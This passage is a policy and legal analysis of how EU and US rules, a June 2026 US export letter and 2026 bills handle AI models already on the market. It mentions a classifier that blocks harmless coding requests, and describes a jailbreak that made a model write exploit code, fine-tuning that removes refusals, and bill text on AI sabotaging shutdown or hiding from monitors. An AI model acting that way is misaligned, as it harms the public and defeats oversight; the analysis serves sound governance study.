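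In the third example, Cedar releases a much better version in 2026 under the old name. The name makes no difference. If Cedar started with a new pre-training run, the version is a new model and must comply from its release. If Cedar built it on the 2025 run, under the guidelines it is still the 2025 model, with the 2027 deadline. Customers usually couldn't tell which Cedar had done. In *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance asks whether models developed further after August 2, 2025 still benefit from what it calls the "legacy clause".

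### Objections to the transition rules

*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by Simmons & Simmons, a law firm that advises the industry, calls it "farcical" for a minor change to trigger duties when the original model has none, and argues that modified versions of older models should also get the transition period. The one-third test largely answers this objection, since the Commission expects few modifications to reach it for now. The objection is stronger for a firm in Maple's position that makes a major modification, because it has to assess a model that the original developer has not yet had to document.

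The rules are arguably also too lenient, particularly toward the original provider. Maple creates a new model if it adds 40 percent to the original computation, but Cedar could double the computation and, on the Commission's reading, still have the same model. This broad definition makes sense for new models because it keeps a provider's safety duties in place through every update. For older models, it postpones those duties until August 2027, however often the model is updated. A provider that improves its model mostly through training after the pre-training run could release several stronger versions before then.

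The one-third test can also miss dangerous changes. A firm can use a tiny fraction of the original computation to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission could still treat such a firm as the provider of a new model, because it calls the test "indicative" and says each case needs its own assessment, but firms will rely on the one-third threshold.

### Can the Commission withdraw an older model before August 2027?

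The Commission could not enforce the obligations for general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request changes, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The headline of a news report the next day said the grace period was over (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But providers of models from before August 2025 have another year to comply, and the Act does not expressly say whether the Commission can use its new powers against those models in the meantime.

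The power to remove a model comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

- take measures to comply with its obligations;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

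On the narrower reading, the Commission cannot enforce the duties against providers of existing models before August 2027, because providers have until then to comply. The Commission's FAQ supports this reading, stating that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to older general-purpose models. A legal commentary on LexBlog also describes the rules as enforceable from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. Wilson Sonsini likewise treats the start of enforcement as depending on when each model was released.

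The broader reading relies on the wording of the Act. Under Article 111, the Act applies to older high-risk systems "only if" their design changes. The article sets no such condition for older general-purpose models. Their providers must take the necessary steps to comply by August 2027, which gives them more time, but the Act still covers the models. Article 93 also does not require a breach before the Commission can request a withdrawal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes noncompliance and serious systemic risk as separate grounds for a request. If that is right, the Commission could ask a provider to withdraw a dangerous older model today, even though the provider has broken no rule.

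The question is unsettled. The wording supports the broader reading considerably when a model poses a serious risk, but much less when the only problem is missing paperwork. The Commission would have trouble explaining to a court why it wrote something else in its FAQ. A provider wanting to keep selling an older model would therefore have a reasonable basis for a legal challenge, which could take up much of the time left before August 2027.

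On either reading, the Commission has to justify a withdrawal, because the provider holds no license to suspend. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, "technical compliance dialogues" remain the Commission's first choice, and it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which a provider can offer commitments on systemic risk that the Commission may make binding. Article 93 does not require this step, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

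The Commission may have another way to act on an older model if the model's provider also runs the chatbot built on it. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and the 2026 amendment confirms that it has the powers of a market surveillance authority over them, including withdrawal and recall. The office could act against a chatbot that breaks a rule already in force, such as a prohibition or the marking requirement, regardless of the model's age. These powers would not help against a model that was dangerous for some other reason, such as its ability to design weapons.

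### Compliance or retirement

The AI Office spent the first year mostly in discussions with providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He takes the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have used the past year to prepare.

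Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the obligations. The guidelines let a provider write one copyright policy for all its models and reuse some safety measures. Complying for an older model should therefore take these providers less work than starting from nothing, though the gaps in old training records will remain.

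A provider could also retire an older model before August 2027 instead of documenting it. For a hosted model, which runs on computers the provider or a partner controls, this means switching off access. The provider would then have sold the model for its whole commercial life without meeting the obligations. The loss of oversight is modest if the model is weak by current standards, but larger if it is a recent version built on an old pre-training run.

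Retirement is less effective for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The provider can take down its own copy, but other people will keep theirs, and they would still have them if the Commission requested the model's withdrawal. If the model has a free and open-source license and poses no systemic risk, its provider is exempt from the documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, even if their copies can no longer be recalled.

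## The export license imposed on two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government stopped two existing AI models within hours, using export rules that it had never before applied to the use of an AI model. The AI company Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both were hosted models, and neither had needed a license. The European Commission has yet to use its own power to withdraw a model.

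### From release to withdrawal

Fable and Mythos shared one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on June 9. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

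Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials learned of the findings and held several tense calls with Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked the company to fix the problem or pull the model, and that it refused.

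At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a license before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any foreign person, wherever located. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. That night Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

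Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On June 26 a second letter allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, but it did not mention Fable (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day.

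### How the letter worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations normally list the items that need a license. Part 744 also lets BIS tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for particular exports. The department does not have to publish the letter or take public comment before sending it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

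The letter imposed a license requirement on Anthropic and made its existing service unlawful at the same moment. Of the five ways to treat existing products, this was closest to a ban until approval, except that it applied to one company. It also shifted the burden of proof to the company. BIS reviews applications under *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the section Lutnick cited, with a presumption of denial. Anthropic would have had to overcome that presumption, while the government needed only to find an "unacceptable risk".

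Unlike Britain's emergency suspensions of medicines, Lutnick's letter had no end date and no expert committee to answer to.

The order applied only to people who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Many customers had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for such customers, warns that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model through an internal tool that passes on prompts automatically.

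The license therefore cut off Americans only because Anthropic's systems did not verify users' nationality. A provider that did so could have kept serving Americans under an identical letter, so an export license is an unreliable way to stop domestic use of a dangerous model.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Whether the letter was lawful depends largely on what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. The regulations cover sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", in which a company releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A person who uses a hosted model sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself.

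| What the government might control | Whom the control would reach | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, its trained parameters | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, if an answer helps someone make or use a controlled item |
| All use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Weakest, because BIS had long left remote use of software alone |

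The letter could not justify cutting off ordinary customers without the last of these. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this authority, although legislatures sometimes pass laws just to settle a doubt.

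The government could reply that using a model can reveal its technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with effort, work out the source code from it.

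The government has a better argument in the second row of the table. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. He considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But this theory justifies blocking only dangerous answers, so to ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block them. The letter also named the models themselves but no controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use.

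### Purpose and procedure

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person on that basis. Commerce did not explain its reasoning publicly, though it could have argued that a narrower rule would be easy to evade because spies hide their nationality.

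The letter also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had first followed the act's process for identifying such a technology, which involves other agencies and public notice (U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global (2026)). He said "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from license applications. His answer does not settle whether the emerging-technology provision required additional steps.

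Anthropic had little formal opportunity to respond. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Upjohn, by contrast, had five months to produce evidence for Panalba and kept selling the drug while it sued. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger would have had to argue mainly that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

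One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court ruled on the order, so the government can use the same legal theory again.

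### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Semafor reports a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits export law much better than the jailbreak does, because it is about who receives a technology.

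Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of an exploit. If these results are correct, switching off Fable did little to limit what an attacker could do. The company also argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

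More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. The government has not published its own assessment, so its case is hard to judge. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the researchers' view seems at odds with an emergency order issued on a Friday evening.

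Some critics suspected that the license requirement was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove a political motive, but published criteria and evidence would have helped the government answer the charge.

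Others objected to the commercial effects. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the same administration, said that ending all foreign use of the best American models undercut the government's own AI export program (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). In an August letter, five Democratic senators warned that customers who cannot predict such interruptions may turn to Chinese models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They supported action against dangerous models but asked for public standards, notice to the company and a way to appeal.

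### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards.
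- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. During ordinary coding, the classifier blocks harmless requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model.

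Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. This left Anthropic in much the same position as the holder of a deemed license, although holders of British licenses of right knew the grounds on which they could lose them.

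### Open-weight models

The same letter could not have applied to a typical open-weight model that was already online. Section 744.22 covers only items that are "subject to" the export regulations, and *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR excludes unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. A model whose license limits who may pass on copies might not qualify for this exclusion. BIS would have had a stronger case before the release, while the weights were still private.

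An earlier rule made the same distinction. In 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models on the export control list. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the rule's exemption for any model that counted as published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the publication exemption too, since Fable was widely available. That seems doubtful, because the company gave users access to the model but kept the model itself private. The claim also conflicts with Anthropic's better argument, that answering prompts does not release the model. If that is correct, it is hard to see how answering prompts could publish the model.

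Commerce could try to narrow the exemption by amending the regulation, which already controls some published encryption software and published files for making guns on automated machine tools. Such a change would raise free speech objections and come too late for copies already downloaded, so the export power is of little use against the models that are hardest to recall.

### The executive order and the August framework

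Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out licensing. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would identify these models through classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners.

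The order provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement for "new AI models". People often describe this as a bar on mandatory licensing, but it does not forbid licensing under another law, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have. The June 12 letter relied on export law and concerned models already on sale, so it probably did not violate the order, though it fit the order's tone badly.

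Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and presented it at a White House meeting on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies there, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, but sources described parts of it to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, a developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release.

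The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. In July the administration cleared a broad release. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a congressman asked him what would make the next company come forward, he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path.

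The opposing view is that the review is legally voluntary, so a developer that skips it breaks no rule by releasing its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. To stop a release, the government would still have to send a letter, which a court might strike down. Companies may also have other reasons to cooperate, such as getting help in finding flaws before release. Even the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

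"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the pressure on the leading American developers of hosted models, but the arrangement lacks much of what makes a license useful. The government has not published the standard, and a company that agrees informally to delay a release has no refusal to challenge in court. The public cannot tell which models the government has examined or what it found.

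The framework reportedly deals with models before their release. For a hosted model already on sale, the government's quickest proven tool is still an export letter, whose legality is uncertain. But the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in 2026, includes a clause that would make its own procedure exclusive.

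## How US bills of 2026 treat models already deployed

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after Commerce withdrew its letter to Anthropic, members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government order a company to stop an AI model. Neither bill would create a license for models. These emergency powers would apply regardless of when a model was released, but each bill has size tests that exclude many models.

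The June letter was one reason for legislating. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down the two models. Bullock argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Congress should replace such improvised powers with legislation, even if the decision to shut down the models was right.

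### What the FRONTIER Act asks of an existing model

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

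The duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

| Provision | Developers it applies to | Does it cover a model released before the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on each model | All frontier developers | Only if the developer substantially modifies the model |
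| Safety framework and yearly audit | Large | Yes, one year after enactment |
| Disclosure statement and fee | Large | Yes, one year after enactment |
| Assessment by a licensed outside organization, at least every six months | Very large | Yes, within a year after Commerce licenses the first organization able to take on the work |
| Emergency order | All frontier developers | Yes, from enactment |

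The model report has to describe the model's intended uses and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. A developer publishes the report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, so an old model that nobody changes never needs one. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Commerce would have 180 days to write detailed criteria.

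That definition does not mention further training. A company that trained an old model to be much more capable, but offered it in the same way as before, could argue that it had not substantially modified it. Commerce could reply that the result is a new model, but the bill does not define "new".

The safety framework reaches further back, because it would have to cover all of a large developer's frontier models, old and new. The developer would have to set risk thresholds and assess whether any of these models could pose a catastrophic risk. This is a retroactive review, but the company would conduct it and choose the thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from Commerce. The company would then have to follow its framework. If it didn't, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day and a court order. So if the framework ruled out selling a model without certain safeguards,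 the company would also be barred from selling its old models without them.

Section 4(k) looks most like a license. It forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and Commerce cannot refuse or revoke it. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Britain's licenses of right were also nearly automatic, but the authority could suspend them.

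The bill does license the outside organizations that assess very large developers. Bullock found an earlier discussion draft unclear about what would happen if an assessor judged a company's precautions inadequate, since a company might hire an assessor, open its records and then do nothing. The introduced bill gives the company 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The bill still sets no penalty for leaving a risk inadequately controlled, unless the company also breaks its own framework. The main addition is the emergency power in section 8.

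### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The steps are as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.
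2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding with its factual basis.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.
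5. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary has to lift it once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

At the hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, which is probably not a high standard. In court, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, because a final order stands unless the judge finds it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

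Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition requires only the risk to be present, so a material chance of a disaster years from now might be enough. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, which would make the power much narrower.

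Anthropic's main defense in June was that other models could do the same things as Fable. The bill only partly settles whether that defense would work. Information does not count toward a catastrophic risk if people can get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", which rules out a rival's chatbot as the source. But weapons assistance counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a rival's public model is publicly available.

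The Secretary can tailor an order to particular users, uses or channels of access, or make it depend on whether the developer has certain safeguards. With such a power, Commerce could have restricted Fable in June until Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, instead of targeting foreigners, which unintentionally cut off everyone.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. could then set the final order aside, but the model would stay suspended during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, no court would ever examine the evidence for it. The June restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, so similar restrictions under this bill could end long before a judge saw the case. But the Secretary could not issue a second provisional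 order on the same facts.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any model made by modifying the suspended model's weights, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This stops a developer from bringing a suspended model back under another name. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would probably not bind an unrelated company that had already downloaded an open-weight model and was running it independently. It also does not automatically cover a model trained on the suspended model's outputs before the order.

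Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used another law to do so. This would rule out another letter like the one in June if the stated reason was the risk of a cyber catastrophe. But Commerce could still restrict a model under export law for a different reason, such as a partner's links to a foreign military. Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence users, so a court would have to decide which concern was the real reason for it.

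### Escape by compute threshold

A compute threshold can exempt models by size, whereas a grandfather clause exempts products by date, so the threshold also exempts future models that fall below it. Cedar's model from the EU example took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is enough for EU law to presume systemic risk but too few for the model to count as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. Cedar would not have to report on it, and the Secretary could not name it in an emergency order, however dangerous it turned out to be.

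The gap matters most if companies can train leading models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic trained Fable 5 with fewer, the bill's emergency power would not have covered that model, which Commerce stopped in June.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved each year, a successor to a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year could match it next year with 7.5 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law. The FRONTIER Act tells Commerce to choose the threshold that best captures dangerous models, taking more efficient methods into account. If those methods make smaller models dangerous, following that instruction would mean lowering the threshold, but the bill allows Commerce only to raise it.

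Further training can bring an existing model under the law, because the bill counts fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run. If Cedar added 8 × 10²⁵ operations to its model, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would become a frontier model. But the definition does not mention computation used to train another model whose outputs served as training data. A company could therefore train a small model on a large one's answers and stay below the threshold, even though the small model might acquire some of the large one's dangerous abilities.

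The exclusivity clause protects only frontier models, so the government could still try to use export law against a smaller one. Oddly, developers below the threshold would have none of the bill's hearings, deadlines or written findings.

A compute threshold is simple to apply. A company can tell before it starts training whether the law will cover its model, and small developers need not pay for tests to show that their models are harmless. A threshold that rises over time also avoids covering ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who files routine reports, but weaker reasons to limit an emergency power to models above the threshold, because by the time the Secretary considers an order, somebody already has evidence about what the model can do.

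### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the other bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering, and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. The bill does not exempt existing systems, so companies would have to add these controls to old models too.

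The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud market prices. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If chips become twice as fast at the same rent, it buys 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the same threshold allows more computation as chips improve. The bill doesn't specify whether to use prices at the time of training or current ones. If current prices apply, an existing model could drop out of the law without being changed. Unlike Commerce under the other bill, Homeland Security could correct this, because it would update the definitions every year.

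The company must also offer the system through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the individual system, a new model is exempt until the year after it first earns that much, while an established one that already does is covered. This would reverse the usual advantage of existing products. Fable and Mythos, released in June 2026, had no revenue in 2025, so on this reading the bill would not have covered them until 2027 at the earliest. If the phrase means all of a company's large AI systems, most leading developers are probably covered already.

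A developer that only posts weights for download does not meet the hosting test. Another company that runs the downloaded model for paying customers could meet the test if it earns enough.

Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
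- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This list is broad for models that act on their own but much narrower for models that people misuse. An AI agent that ignored its operator's instructions in a hospital could qualify even if nobody was hurt. A jailbreak that researchers find before anyone exploits it might not qualify, because it has caused no deaths or damage and the model may have hidden nothing. Congressman Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June episode and to models with "insufficient guardrails". As written, the bill would probably not have allowed an order against Fable, because the concern was about what hackers might do later.

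Under the bill, Homeland Security would consider requiring controls that companies can use when there is a "credible risk" of an incident. This affects which controls a company must build, but does not let the government order their use before an incident.

A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The department would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The order would have no expiry date, whereas every order under the FRONTIER Act lapses unless the Secretary acts again.

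### Other proposals for existing models

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is closer to a precondition for sale. The Department of Energy would run a testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and supply information on request, and could not deploy a model unless they did, but their models would not have to pass the tests. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill has no separate rule for existing models, but it treats providing access to a model as deploying it. A company that kept a hosted model online would therefore probably have to cooperate, while one that had released an open-weight model years earlier could argue that its deployment was over.

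Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, is the proposal that deals most directly with existing models. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and it applies to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover Cedar's model if the company earned or spent enough. Anthropic says the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

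Under this framework, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to customers, old ones included. An independent evaluator would review the report. The framework then offers legislators a choice of enforcement powers. One option would let an agency restrict access to "already-deployed models" in extreme cases, after one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
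- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The first three violations would come close to shifting the burden of proof to the company, because the agency would not have to show that a model was dangerous. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. One would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under that limit, the agency could not use the fourth ground if evaluators missed a danger that government testers had found. Another would require the agency to sue for any remedy, except a temporary one in an imminent emergency. Anthropic's preference for limits is unsurprising because it would be subject to these rules, but it had also just seen a government order with few limits.

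On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presents five principles as an early outline of possible legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants government agencies or licensed outside organizations to test frontier models, and the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that present an unacceptable risk. He also wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. These powers would mostly apply before customers get a model, but under another of his principles, evaluators embedded in each company could also examine the safeguards on models already in use.

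| Proposal | Models covered | When the government could stop an existing model | What it would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | When the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | That adequate evidence supports the order, if the developer requests a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing, hosted, with enough revenue | After a covered incident | That the incident occurred |
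| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | When the developer does not cooperate with testing | That the developer did not comply |
| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, from large developers | In extreme cases, after a listed violation | That the violation occurred, possibly in court |

### Can an emergency order replace a license?

Supporters of emergency powers can point to several advantages over a license. The government does not have to process an application for every existing model, so it avoids a backlog like the one that overwhelmed EPA's pesticide office. It also does not have to choose between disrupting users and tolerating unlawful sales, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes. The FRONTIER Act would also give developers most of what the Democratic senators asked for after the June order, including notice in most cases, written reasons and a way to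 appeal.

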